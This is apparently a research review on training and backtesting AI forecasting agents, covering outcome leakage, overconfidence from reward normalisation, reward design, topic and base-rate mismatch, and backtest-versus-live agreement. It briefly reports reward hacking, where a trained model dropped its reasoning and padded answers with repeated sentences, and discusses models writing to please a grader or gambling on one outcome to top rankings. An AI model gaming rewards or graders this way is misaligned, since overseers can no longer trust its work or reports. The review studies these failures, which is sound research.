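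Even if every document is clean, one training question can give away the answer to another. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a model trains on a question about who will win an election and then on one about who will win the primaries. The winner of the election must also have won a primary, so the model can answer the second question from memory, and the algorithm rewards it for doing so.

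A time split between training and test questions doesn't prevent this leak, because both questions are in the training set. The model learns to recall outcomes, which doesn't help with questions whose outcomes it hasn't seen. Unlike other leaks, this one doesn't inflate the test score.

When a model trains on questions in date order, it trains on those about the primaries before those about the election. But Paleka and colleagues object that this teaches the model to forecast only over short horizons. By the time it reaches a question about June, it has trained on the outcomes from May, so it is no longer forecasting June from its original cutoff.

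If questions overlap in time, a model trained on them in date order can still see outcomes from after a forecast date before it makes that forecast. Suppose a question has a forecast date of 1 January and resolves on 1 April. If the researchers sort by resolution date, the model trains on outcomes from February and March before making the 1 January forecast. To avoid this, they would have to hold back every outcome from after 1 January until the model has made that forecast. A year of resolved questions would then allow about 52 rounds of forecasting and learning with one-week horizons, but only two with six-month horizons.

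It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training in date order and random order. In their 2025 experiment, Turtel and colleagues used each question only once, in date order, because on repeated passes the model "learns the future". Yet OpenForecaster-8B went through its training set five times and still improved on later questions. Its training set may have been less vulnerable to this problem because each generated question came from a different article.

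A single pass through the training data probably leaves a model with little memory of any one outcome. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment with planted answers, one news report stating the outcome improved a model's score by only about 0.01, and a reward contains much less information than a news report. Memorisation is a bigger concern with AlphaBet, which trains on each event at about four different dates, with the same outcome each time. But this version did better on later events than one trained on a single date per event (0.626 against 0.668), so the extra dates helped more than any memorisation hurt.

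Documents that leak later information can also teach a model the wrong skill. In *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a large model research 12,378 resolved questions from Manifold to produce examples for smaller models to copy. When the large model could search without a date limit, only 7.0% of a sample of 200 examples were free of later information. When its searches were cut off three days before each question's resolution date, 88.5% were. The large model got fewer answers right with the cutoff, but the smaller models learned more from those examples. The examples produced without the cutoff had largely shown them how to look up an answer.

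Paleka and colleagues would like a training method that penalises memorisation, but they don't propose one. Lee and colleagues suggest using past facts that models remember poorly, such as which of two quantities was larger, or adding invented events with different outcomes so that memory becomes unreliable. If these methods worked, models could also be trained on events from before their cutoff, which are much more numerous than those after it. At present, a model can answer many questions about those earlier events from memory, so it gains little by searching or reasoning.

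### Better judgement or remembered events?

The basic safeguard is to split training and test questions by date. Forecast-Dojo's training events all closed before March 2026 and its test events all opened in March or later, so a model can't have memorised a test answer during training. But it may have picked up useful background. For example, a model that has learned who won the 2024 election will forecast the politics of 2025 better, even if its judgement hasn't improved. Giving the trained and untrained models the same recent news reduces this advantage but may not remove it.

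Ye and colleagues went further in AlphaBet by separating the search from the forecast. They saved the articles that GLM-4.5-Air found before and after training, then had both versions of the model forecast from each set without searching again. Both versions also forecast without articles.

| Forecaster | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
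| Untrained model | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| Trained model | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

The total improvement is 0.074, from 0.702 to 0.628. About 0.015 of this comes from better articles and about 0.06 from better forecasts based on the same articles. The articles found by the trained model also improved the forecasts of GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 0.011 and 0.012, so the evidence in them was useful in general.

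The scores without articles are evidence against memory as the main explanation. If training had taught the model a lot about recent events, it should have forecast well without news. Instead, the trained model scored 0.765, about the same as giving every outcome an equal probability. The untrained model scored worse, probably because it was overconfident, so training seems to have made the model more cautious when it knew little. The trained model's lead over the untrained one grew from 0.035 without articles to about 0.06 with them, which suggests that it also learned to use the articles better.

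OpenForecaster-8B shows a similar effect outside forecasting. After it trained on news, its stated confidence became more accurate on unrelated tests of general facts and science. Its forecasts for long-term questions also contradicted each other less often overall, by 15% on one measure according to the detailed results (the main text gives 44%). But its probabilities for an event and its opposite became 46% more inconsistent.

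Future-as-Label is harder to interpret. Turtel and colleagues state that all its training events came after the model's cutoff, but Qwen3's developer has not published a cutoff and did not release the model until April 2025. The model's pretraining data could have included some outcomes from the training period and a few from the start of the test period. Training might then have taught the model to rely more on faintly memorized information, which would also help on those early test questions. The untrained model's score of 0.247 suggests that it made little use of such information before this training. Limiting the test to questions that opened after April 2025 would settle whether memorization contributed to the improvement.

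### Drift towards 0% and 100%

Training on outcomes can make a model far too confident. In a 2025 experiment by Turtel and colleagues, a model trained with standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, with many at exactly 0% or 100%. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, it called the probability "almost zero" and answered 0.000.

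One cause is a step that the standard algorithm adds to the calculation in the first table. After subtracting the average reward, it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for that question. This makes sense in mathematics because it puts easy and hard problems on the same scale, but in forecasting it removes information about the size of the mistake. A forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is 10% will usually gain a little and occasionally lose a lot. After the division, the large loss counts about the same as one of the small gains.

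Ye and colleagues worked out where this pushes the forecasts. Let q be the probability that the evidence supports, and let σ₁ and σ₀ be the standard deviations of the rewards if the event happens and if it doesn't. With a large group of answers, the algorithm moves the model towards

target = (q/σ₁) / (q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀)

This target equals q only if the two standard deviations are the same. Suppose q is 10% and the model's forecasts are all close to 10%. With a Brier reward, a small change in the forecast changes the reward about nine times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't, so σ₁ is about nine times σ₀ and the target is 1.2%. Once the forecasts have fallen to 5%, the target is 0.6%. By the same calculation, forecasts near 90% move towards 98.8%, while forecasts of 50% don't move.

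Future-as-Label, OpenForecaster and AlphaBet avoid this problem by leaving out the division. When Turtel and colleagues did this in 2025, the share of extreme forecasts fell from 39.3% to 7.9%. Ye and colleagues compared both versions of the algorithm on GLM-4.5-Air. They found that the division made the probabilities significantly worse but had no significant effect on how often the model's top choice was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

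Repeated training on the same questions is another cause. Once a model remembers that an event happened, its best forecast for that question is 100%. Lee and colleagues see such forecasts as a sign that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly, and recommend *early stopping*, or ending training before this happens. Researchers need a separate set of questions, not used in the final test, to choose when to stop. For AlphaBet, this set contained events that closed in January and February 2026, before the test period. Future-as-Label didn't use early stopping, but its scores kept improving throughout its single pass through the training data.

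The choice of reward matters too. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the model had no reason to report its confidence honestly, and its probabilities became worse than useless. Rewarding only the Brier score caused the opposite problem. The model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. They solved this by adding the two rewards together. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model reports a confidence of c, the expected reward is

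p + p² − (c − p)²

The last term penalizes misreported confidence, so the model still gets the highest expected reward by reporting its confidence accurately. The first term comes from rewarding accuracy and encourages guessing. For an answer with a 10% chance of being right, the maximum expected reward is 0.11. Without the accuracy reward, it would be 0.01, barely more than the zero for answering "Unknown". With the combined reward, the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

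Mistakes in the recorded outcomes lower the average score of extreme forecasts. If the answer to a question is no but is recorded as yes, a forecast of 0.1% gets a log score of −6.9. Paleka and colleagues show that when a fixed share of outcomes is wrong, a model can get a better log score by keeping its forecasts away from 0% and 100% than by reporting the true probabilities. They cite error rates of 1% to 5% for one set of automatically resolved questions. Training on such records can therefore teach a model to be slightly too cautious about events that are almost certain.

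### Rewarding the reasoning

A reward based only on the outcome can reinforce poor research. Afifi and colleagues published a transcript of their trained agent forecasting, as of 11 June 2026, whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The agent read about his withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018 and searched for his position in the 2024 campaign. The filter blocked two pages it tried to open. The agent answered 20%, the meeting didn't happen, and the forecast got an excellent Brier score of 0.04. This was a test, but in training the same result would have reinforced searches that were two years out of date.

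This seems to be common. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) checked 150 transcripts from leading models on 30 open Polymarket questions for errors such as overstated evidence and unexplained changes in probability. Forecasts with such errors turned out right about as often as those without. This shows that a single outcome is a poor way to tell good reasoning from bad, though 30 questions are too few to show that good reasoning is useless.

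The reward therefore excludes the outcome. A second language model, GLM-5.2, grades each stage of the research on its searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and notes. Each stage gets a score between 0 and 1, or −1 for a serious fault such as an invented fact. Because grading doesn't require the outcome, this method also works on questions that haven't resolved yet.

In live evaluations, the resulting model, DeepForecaster, scored 0.151 on 229 ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.192 before reinforcement learning. On 126 Polymarket questions, it scored 0.147, compared with 0.162 before reinforcement learning and 0.134 for the human forecasts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.153 on the Polymarket questions, but a difference of 0.006 on so few questions doesn't show which model is better. DeepForecaster also had a note-taking tool that its competitors lacked, and that tool alone had improved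 the untrained model's score from 0.221 to 0.193.

The training algorithm made a large difference. A second version, trained with the same grades but a different algorithm, scored 0.176 on ForecastBench and 0.160 on Polymarket, where it was hardly better than before reinforcement learning. The first version's good results may therefore be partly due to chance or to the algorithm.

The main risk of grading the reasoning is that the model learns to write what the grader likes. Turtel and colleagues make this objection to language-model judges in general, because a judge with the same information as the forecaster can pass on its own biases. The outcome is a noisy measure, but the model can't change it by writing persuasively.

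A combined reward could reduce both problems. In their 2025 experiment, Turtel and colleagues kept the Brier reward but took points away for gibberish, switching languages and failing to explain the forecast, and could add points for a good explanation. They introduced these rules mainly to keep training stable, after the version without the division had begun mixing Chinese and English in its answers. Lee and colleagues propose also rewarding consistent reasoning and correct answers to related smaller questions, such as who will win each of the main states in an election. This would give the model several outcomes to learn from instead of one, although results in different states tend to be correlated.

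## Do past resolved questions resemble the open ones that matter now?

People usually want to know how well a model will forecast questions that are still open, and those may differ in kind from the questions in a backtest.

Suppose a health ministry wants to forecast outbreaks with an agent that did well in FABench. Only 24 of the 287 FABench questions are about health, so most cover topics the ministry won't ask about. The answer was yes for 62% of FABench questions, but it may be yes far less often for the ministry's questions, because most local outbreaks never become epidemics. The relationship between evidence and outcomes may also have changed. For example, a rise in infections that once predicted full hospitals may not do so after a vaccination campaign.

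The ministry can measure differences between past and open questions in topic or in the share of yes answers, and partly correct for them. If the same evidence now predicts different outcomes than it used to, the ministry can't correct for that until new outcomes reveal the change.

### How far ahead can a clean test look?

A clean backtest can't have a horizon longer than the time since the model's training cutoff. GPT-6 Astra's stated cutoff is 30 April 2026, so a test run on 5 December 2026 can have a horizon of at most 219 days. If the tester distrusts the stated cutoff and counts from the release date, 3 September, the maximum is 93 days.

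The limit also leaves few chances to ask longer questions. Within those 219 days, a tester can ask a one-week question on about 212 dates, but a 180-day question on only about 39. Those 39 dates are so close together that the forecasts all depend on much the same events.

FABench's horizons are shorter than its deadlines suggest. The deadlines in the July set run to 184 days after the forecast date, but Wang and colleagues included only questions that had resolved by 17 September, 78 days after the forecast date. They describe the horizons of their March set as reaching nearly two years, because one deadline is 671 days away. But their paper appeared in October 2026, so no outcome in that set can have taken more than about eight months to arrive. Any question in the paper with a deadline in 2027 or later must have resolved early, and a model can sometimes deduce the answer from that.

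Moving the forecast date back does not get round the limit. A question asked in January 2020 about January 2025 has a five-year horizon, but GPT-6 Astra's training text probably contains the answer. A question asked in July 2021 about July 2026 resolves after the training cutoff, but the training text covers almost five years of the news in between, so the model is forecasting less than three months ahead.

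Even a small overlap between a model's training data and the period a test covers can matter. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes BTF-2, whose questions date from October 2025 and resolved by the end of that year. Claude Opus 4.7, which has a January 2026 cutoff, appeared to use later knowledge in its forecasts, so the researchers compared only models with earlier cutoffs. Avoiding leakage more carefully shortens the forecasting horizons, which makes the test less like the long-range questions that governments and companies often care about.

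Testing an older model would allow longer forecasting horizons. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) reports a training cutoff of about October 2023 for Qwen2.5-32B, so by December 2026 the model could be tested on three-year questions that resolved after its cutoff. But in the paper's test of 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, the model did not do significantly better than a constant forecast equal to the overall share of yes answers. Its results on three-year questions would therefore reveal little about how well a 2026 model forecasts.

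Live tests can use questions with any horizon, but someone has to wait for the answers. Chai and colleagues tested DeepForecaster live on ForecastBench questions that had resolved by 16 September 2026 and on Polymarket questions from 31 August to 5 September. Scores published so soon after a live test begins also come from questions that resolve quickly.

### Which topics do the questions cover?

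The supply of questions depends on what people bet on and what organisations publish. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a table of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, of which 3,353 (52%) are about security and defence. Almost all of these come from one database of armed conflict and follow a few templates, such as whether conflict will increase in a given region. Just over half of the 914 questions from Polymarket are about sport. Manifold users also ask each other whether they will go to the gym that day. In FABench, 142 of the 287 questions are about finance and the economy.

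The mix of topics matters because agents do better on some topics than others. Averaged over the eight FABench models, the Brier Index ranges from 49.1 on culture to 63.2 on health, while the five leading models are within about a point of each other overall. Changing the mix of topics could therefore change a score far more than switching between the leading models.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern without search tools. The four Claude models they tested differed by at most 0.009 in overall Brier score on the later questions, but Claude Opus 4.1's score ranged from 0.102 on geopolitics to 0.205 on sport. Some of that gap may come from different shares of yes answers in each topic. The geopolitics score rests on only 34 questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on them, scoring 0.229, so good results on a topic may not carry over even to a newer version of the same model.

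The mix of questions can also change which forecaster scores better. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which half the questions are coin flips and half are about rare events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but answers 50% to every coin flip. Another answers 5% to every rare event but has some skill on the coin flips, scoring 0.15 on them. The table adds a user who mostly asks about rare events.

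| Forecaster | Brier score if half the questions are about rare events | Brier score if nine in ten are |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect on rare events | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| Skilled on coin flips | 0.099 | 0.058 |

The forecaster who is skilled on coin flips wins the test, but anyone worried about rare disasters should choose the other one.

A user can partly correct for this by weighting each topic's score according to how often they expect to ask about that topic. This requires enough test questions on each topic, and FABench has only 13 on weather and 15 on geopolitics. Weighting also can't correct for topics that the test leaves out.

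### How often is the answer yes?

Most Polymarket questions are about whether something notable will happen, and usually it doesn't. Ye and colleagues built Hindcast from a pool of 3,427 resolved markets, of which 2,851 (83%) ended in no. They then balanced the yes and no answers so that a model couldn't do well by always answering no. That makes sense for a test of research skill, but a model tuned on the balanced set will predict yes too often in the real market.

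Bayes' rule gives the correction. It uses odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the evidence. In a balanced set, the odds beforehand are 1. A forecast of 0.8 has odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the evidence must be four times as likely when the answer is yes as when it is no.

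If only 17% of answers are yes, the odds beforehand are 0.17/0.83, or about 0.205. The same evidence then gives

new odds = 4 × 0.205 = 0.82
new probability = 0.82/1.82 = 0.45

A forecast of 80% should therefore be about 45%. Without the correction, the model's expected Brier score on such questions is (0.8 − 0.45)² + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.37, much worse than always answering 50%. The correction lowers it to 0.25.

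The calculation assumes that evidence of a given kind is equally reliable in both sets. That assumption is probably wrong for Hindcast, because the researchers kept only markets where earlier Reddit posts strongly supported the winning side. Similar posts would be less reliable in the full pool, so even 45% would probably be too high for a model tuned on Hindcast.

The user also has to estimate what share of the open questions will resolve yes, and this share differs between past sets. In FABench's March sets, it was 22% for the Polymarket questions and 63% for the agent-written ones. The share depends partly on wording. Asking whether growth will stay at or below 0.6%, instead of whether it will exceed 0.6%, turns a no into a yes without making the question any harder. The best guide is therefore a set of resolved questions written the same way as the open ones.

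### When the evidence stops meaning the same thing

Reweighting topics and adjusting for the share of yes answers both assume that the same evidence still predicts the same outcome. Suppose that in calm years, a central bank that has held its interest rate five times in a row holds it again nine times in ten. A model that learns this rule and answers 90% will average a Brier score of 0.09. If inflation then rises and the true chance of another hold falls to 50%, the same answer will average 0.41. A backtest on only the calm years can't reveal this weakness, and training on their outcomes would reinforce the rule.

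Forecasting agents sometimes extrapolate from past frequencies after something has disrupted the process that produced them. Liptay and colleagues had expert human forecasters review 130 of Claude Opus 4.6's worst forecasts. The experts found serious reasoning errors in 24, and this was one of the recurring ones. The review can't show how common the error is, because it covered only forecasts that had gone badly.

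Models that forecast series of numbers have a similar problem. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on newly arriving data, including the flow of the Potomac River. In one case, the flow dropped quickly just after the forecast began, and all the highlighted models reacted too slowly and predicted too much water. For air pollution, several models predicted the general rise but underestimated its sharp early part.

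### Hundreds of questions, one election

Questions from the same period aren't independent, because one event can settle many of them. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about US politics in 2025, many of which depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest forecaster allows for both results, but one who only wants to top the ranking can pick a winner and answer every question as if that candidate had already won.

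Suppose candidates A and B are equally likely to win, and each of 100 questions has a 90% chance of resolving yes if A wins and a 10% chance if B wins. The honest forecast is 50% on every question, which always scores 0.25. A gambler who assumes A will win forecasts 90% on every question, and can expect to score 0.09 if A wins and 0.73 if B wins. That averages 0.41, far worse than the honest score, but half the time the gambler will easily beat the honest forecaster. If a second gambler bets on B, one of the two gamblers will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster.

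This can happen by accident. If a tester compares many models with different biases, the one that happens to lean towards the right result will rank highest, and its score will overstate its skill. Paleka and colleagues consider it unclear whether current models bet consistently enough to benefit.

Correlation also makes a test less precise than its size suggests. If the average correlation between questions is ρ, then N questions are worth only

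N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 287 questions and a correlation of just 0.02, that is about 43. FABench limits the problem by allowing only one main question for each group of related events. But its plan for the July set included the earnings of 45 large US companies and the prices of 20 market instruments, and one shock to the economy could affect most of those. Wang and colleagues calculate their margins of error by resampling individual questions, which treats the questions as independent and probably makes the margins too narrow.

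Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with its own forecast date. Changing only the resolution dates isn't enough, because questions resolving in spring and autumn 2025 could still depend on the same election. In the numerical example, a gambler who picks a side in three unrelated elections beats the honest forecaster overall only by guessing all three correctly, which has a one-in-eight chance. The horizon limit also restricts this approach, since the 219 days available for GPT-6 Astra can fit two separate 90-day periods but not two six-month periods.

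### Do backtests agree with live tests?

The best evidence would come from many agents that forecast both past and open questions. Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025), in *Bench to the Future*, compared their backtest with forecasts made on the open internet before the answers were known, and concluded that the backtest can produce "comparable" results. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes the result as a match between the rankings of agents, but doesn't report a correlation or the number of agents. Rankings could match even if the backtest scores were too good, because leaks that improved every agent's Brier score by 0.03 would not change their order.

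FutureSearch also points to its own agent, which it developed on past questions. On the third edition of the benchmark, which has 1,907 questions, the agent leads the best single-model agent by 0.010. It was also first among 163 bots in a live Metaculus tournament that was still running when the company published its article. This is good evidence that improvements made on past questions can carry over to open ones. But it comes from one system, chosen by a company that sells access to it, and it doesn't show whether the other agents would rank in the same order on open questions. FutureSearch treats live tournaments as the final test, because a team that keeps adjusting an agent to the same past questions can overfit to them.

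BTF-2 allows a narrower check on identical questions. Liptay and colleagues let four models search the store of saved pages, then gave the same models summaries that other agents had compiled from the live web in October 2025. Three of the four scored within 0.005 of their first result. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.131 with its own searches and 0.153 with the summaries. The saved pages therefore seem about as useful as the live web was at the time, which supports the reconstruction of past evidence. But the models made both sets of forecasts after the outcomes were known, so this isn't a comparison with live forecasting.

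Chai and colleagues found a 0.92 correlation between their filtered backtest and FutureX. This result is more specific, but it comes from five systems and one live week. Their own system entered four weekly rounds in April and May 2026, and its results varied with each week's questions.

Live tests can also disagree with each other. In the tests of DeepForecaster, where lower scores are better, DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat GPT-5.5 on Polymarket questions (0.153 to 0.205) but lost to it on ForecastBench (0.199 to 0.184), although both models used the same kind of search software. No single backtest could have matched both rankings. Researchers need to know how closely two live tests would agree before they attribute a mismatch between a backtest and a live test to the backtest.

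The sharpest disagreement between fixed benchmarks and live data comes from LiveHouse-TS. Wen and colleagues ranked eight numerical forecasting models using a score that covers each model's whole range of predicted values. Chronos-2 came first on three fixed benchmarks, with TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 close behind. On about a month of live data from ten sources, Moirai-2.0 and Toto-1.0 ranked at the top, while Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 dropped to the bottom. Wen and colleagues conclude that the leaders on fixed benchmarks are less robust when conditions change.

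Their other results cast doubt on that explanation. When they scored only each model's central forecast, the three leaders from the fixed benchmarks also had the three best average ranks on the live data. Across four weekly rankings that used the original score, the models that placed first included Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5. Some of the reversal may come from the scoring method, which treats a single-number forecast as if it expressed complete certainty. The live data also came from different sources than the fixed benchmarks did. The study therefore shows that rankings can change a great deal between tests, but it doesn't show that the passage of time caused the change.

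### Trading strategies after the backtest

Paleka and colleagues repeat a warning from finance that a risky strategy can do very well in a backtest and later fall back to the average. Selection alone can cause this. If a fund tests 100 unrelated strategies on four years of prices, and none has any skill, the best will have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.25 by luck and an expected ratio of zero after launch. Similarly, a developer who tries 100 prompts on the same past questions and keeps the best one should expect it to do somewhat worse on new questions.

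That is a reason to expect a decline, but it doesn't measure one. The closest measurement is the FinCAD experiment, in which even the uncorrected backtest predicted fairly well how the models ranked in 2025. But the 2025 test also used past data, and nobody had risked any money.

Real trading would be a stricter but noisier test of the forecasts. FutureSearch points out that profit also depends on when a trader buys and sells, how much they bet, what fees they pay and whether the other side of the trade knows more. So a forecaster could be as accurate after launch as in the backtest and still lose money.

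### From two months to ten years

The available results by forecast horizon cover only weeks or months. FutureSearch ran Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting in two research programs, its own and one from the model's developer. The two did equally well on questions 30 days ahead. At 60 days, the Brier score worsened to 0.154 in the developer's program but stayed at about 0.145 in FutureSearch's. The difference is only just statistically significant, and FutureSearch made several such comparisons, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, a test limited to 30 days would have missed it.

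In Hindcast, the horizon seemed to matter less. Ye and colleagues tested two small models, moving the forecast date from the end of each market's life back to a quarter of the way through. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell only from 63.4% to 61.0%, and its Brier score stayed near 0.21. But these models may have been too weak to use the extra evidence. The more capable agents in Forecast-Dojo improved clearly as events approached. Li and colleagues didn't separate their questions by time since the cutoff, and list this as a limitation.

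None of these results supports extrapolating to ten years. A model can often do well over two months by assuming that things will stay roughly as they are, but over ten years new governments and technologies can change which evidence matters. ForecastBench has asked ten-year questions, but they won't resolve until the mid-2030s, when today's models will be long out of date.

FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* proposes measuring how consistent agents' forecasts are to help rank the agents before any question resolves. An agent that gives an event a 30% chance by 2030 and a 20% chance by 2035 must be wrong about at least one of them. FutureSearch found that more consistent agents also tend to be more accurate. But researchers can check that relationship only on questions that have resolved, which excludes any that will never have a recorded answer. An agent can also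 be perfectly consistent and still be wrong about the next decade.

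## Does the method work for judgements other than forecasts of news events?

Researchers have also used resolved cases to train and test models on expert judgements, such as which research idea will work or which compound will prove toxic. These cases rarely come with a resolution rule written in advance, so someone has to decide afterwards what counts as success, usually from records kept for other purposes.

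### Which research idea will work?

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained small models to predict which of two ideas would score higher on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI methods. The outcomes come from Papers with Code, a now-closed website that ranked published results. A language model read the papers and described each idea without its name, date or results. The dataset has 11,488 pairs of ideas about language processing, including 869 for testing.

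The tested model sees each pair of ideas twice, once in each order, and gets credit only if it chooses correctly both times. Random guessing therefore scores 25%, and a model that always picks the first idea scores zero.

| Model | Main test | Other fields, papers from 2024 on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training, with reasoning | 25.3% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-8B trained to give only the answer | 77.1% | 45.7% |
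| Qwen3-8B trained to explain its answer | 71.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 61.1% | 46.0% |

The main test doesn't measure forecasting, because the training and test ideas aren't separated by date. For each leaderboard, the researchers grouped the ideas by year and put about 80% of each group in the training set. A model judging two older ideas may therefore have already trained on later results and learned which kinds of method eventually won.

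In the second test, which used newer papers from fields such as speech synthesis, the trained model's 16-point lead over GPT-5 disappeared. GPT-5's score also fell by 15 points, so these pairs were probably harder. The field and the dates both changed, so the result doesn't show which change removed the lead. Qwen3 came out in April 2025, so its training data may include some of the 2024 papers.

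Mule and colleagues had trouble getting explanations through reinforcement learning alone. A correct answer earned 3 points, a wrong one lost 3, and following the required format earned up to 1 more. Partway through training, the model stopped writing reasoning but still earned the format points. When the researchers penalised answers shorter than 600 characters, it repeated the same three or four sentences before answering. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

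Training the model on a small set of explanations from published papers before reinforcement learning made its reasoning coherent. But the model trained by reinforcement learning alone scored slightly higher on the main test, at 72.7%. The model's written reasoning may therefore have little to do with how it makes its choice.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used a proper time split in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of research ideas to predict which idea in each pair would win. Each pair was compared on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the idea that did better on most of them. Both ideas came from the same paper, because a method can win a comparison between papers just by having better data or a larger model. The 1,585 test pairs each had at least one idea that appeared after 1 June 2024, the model's stated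 cutoff. The system could search for papers, but only those published before that date.

Training raised accuracy from about 52% to 77%. The outcomes needed a lot of checking because the software that extracted them sometimes treated a high score as good when a low one was better. Reviewers found wrong labels in 11% of a sample in the first of four rounds of checks and 2.5% in the last, but they did not check the training pairs this way.

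Wen, Si and colleagues also asked 25 specialists to judge 45 of the pairs, with five people on each. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs and the system on 29. The researchers call this a large margin, but with so few pairs the difference could be luck. The best specialists on each topic, chosen with hindsight, were right on 27 pairs.

### Predicting an experiment before running it

Papers leave out many of the experiments behind them. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 2,653 individual AI experiments, which together took about 172,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Each record describes a change to a fixed starting set-up, such as a new learning rate, and the resulting gain or loss in performance. Claude Opus 5 read some of the records in its prompt, with no further training, and predicted the results of other experiments.

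Across five set-ups, the rank correlation between predicted and actual gains averaged 0.506 without past records and 0.774 with them. A stricter test split the records by set-up instead of by date, so the model had only results from other set-ups. With them, the correlation rose from 0.628 to 0.729.

Giving the model past records helped more than having it do more reasoning. In one set-up, raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the correlation from 0.609 to 0.648. Keeping the lowest setting and adding past records increased it to 0.892.

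Results from other set-ups can also mislead. Variants of Muon, an optimiser (an algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training), had mostly helped elsewhere. A simple statistical method that copied the results of similar experiments therefore predicted that a variant would improve the score of a set-up called Nanochat by 0.018. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant worsened its score by 0.036. Claude, without any records, had predicted that the score would worsen by 0.035.

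Being good at science in general may not be enough to make a model good at scientific forecasting. The title of a 2026 paper gives its finding: *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. The paper's leakage check flags an answer only if it names something first released after the cutoff, so a model that remembers a result without naming anything new would pass. Checking written claims in news forecasts has the same weakness.

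### Why random splits flatter drug models

In drug discovery, the outcome is often a laboratory result, such as whether a compound is toxic. Companies that record the date they register each compound can easily split their data by time. Outside researchers often can't, because most public datasets lack dates, according to *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026). A common alternative is to split the compounds at random.

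Splitting compounds randomly into training and test sets overstates a model's accuracy because chemists make compounds in families whose members differ only slightly. Suppose a company has 100 families of ten compounds, and any two members of a family have the same toxicity result 90% of the time. If 80% of the compounds go into the training set, almost every test compound has a close relative there. A model that has learned no chemistry can then be right about 90% of the time by copying the relative's result.

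The next year, 60% of the company's new compounds belong to new families, where this model can only guess. Its accuracy is then

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%

A time split would have given roughly this figure if new families had appeared at the same rate in earlier years. Keeping each family entirely on one side of the split would have given 50%, which is too pessimistic because 40% of the new compounds have known relatives.

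The pattern is similar in real data. The survey cites Sheridan, who found that time splits gave the most realistic estimates of later performance, while splits that made the test compounds very different from the training compounds gave estimates that were too low. A popular compromise is to keep all compounds with the same core structure in either the training set or the test set. This can still give estimates that are too high, because similar compounds sometimes have different cores.

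*Investigation of a Data Split Strategy Involving the Time Axis* (2022) compared random and time splits for predicting eight kinds of adverse drug event. The random split gave higher scores for six. According to the paper, a time split can also mislead when the inputs include existing knowledge about a drug. One likely reason is that database curators keep adding to a drug's description after it goes on sale, much as statistical offices revise old GDP figures.

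*Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery* (2026) gives a related example. Chemists keep discovering new toxicophores, the parts of molecules that make them toxic. If the data are split randomly, a model can learn about a recently discovered toxicophore in training and then use it to "predict" the toxicity of older compounds.

Time splits give noisier results than random splits, though, because a tester can repeat a random split many times. *Analyzing Learned Molecular Representations for Property Prediction* (2019), which used data from the drug companies Amgen and Novartis, had only one time split for each dataset. Moving the dividing date and repeating the test, as Tashman recommended for economic series, would reduce the noise if the records cover enough years.

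### Could a model from 1911 discover relativity?

A more ambitious backtest tests whether a model can make a past discovery rather than forecast an event. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein presented in 1915. The right answer is unusually well established because physicists have tested the theory for a century. The hard part is the time split, because everything the model reads must be free of later knowledge.

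Independent researchers have tried smaller versions. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"; Zhang Jiaxin, 2026) describes a model that Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it physical evidence that later led to quantum mechanics and relativity. On the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the modern idea of photons. Most of its attempts failed, and it often just imitated the language of old physics books.

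Failures like these are weak evidence about larger models. In April 2026, the largest historical model that Levine and colleagues knew of was their own 13-billion-parameter talkie. They had not yet reported whether it could arrive at later inventions, such as the 1935 helicopter patent, but they had reported the results of a simpler test. They showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few example computer programs and asked for new ones. All the correct programs were one line long or small changes to an example. In one, a model changed a plus sign to a minus, which turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it.

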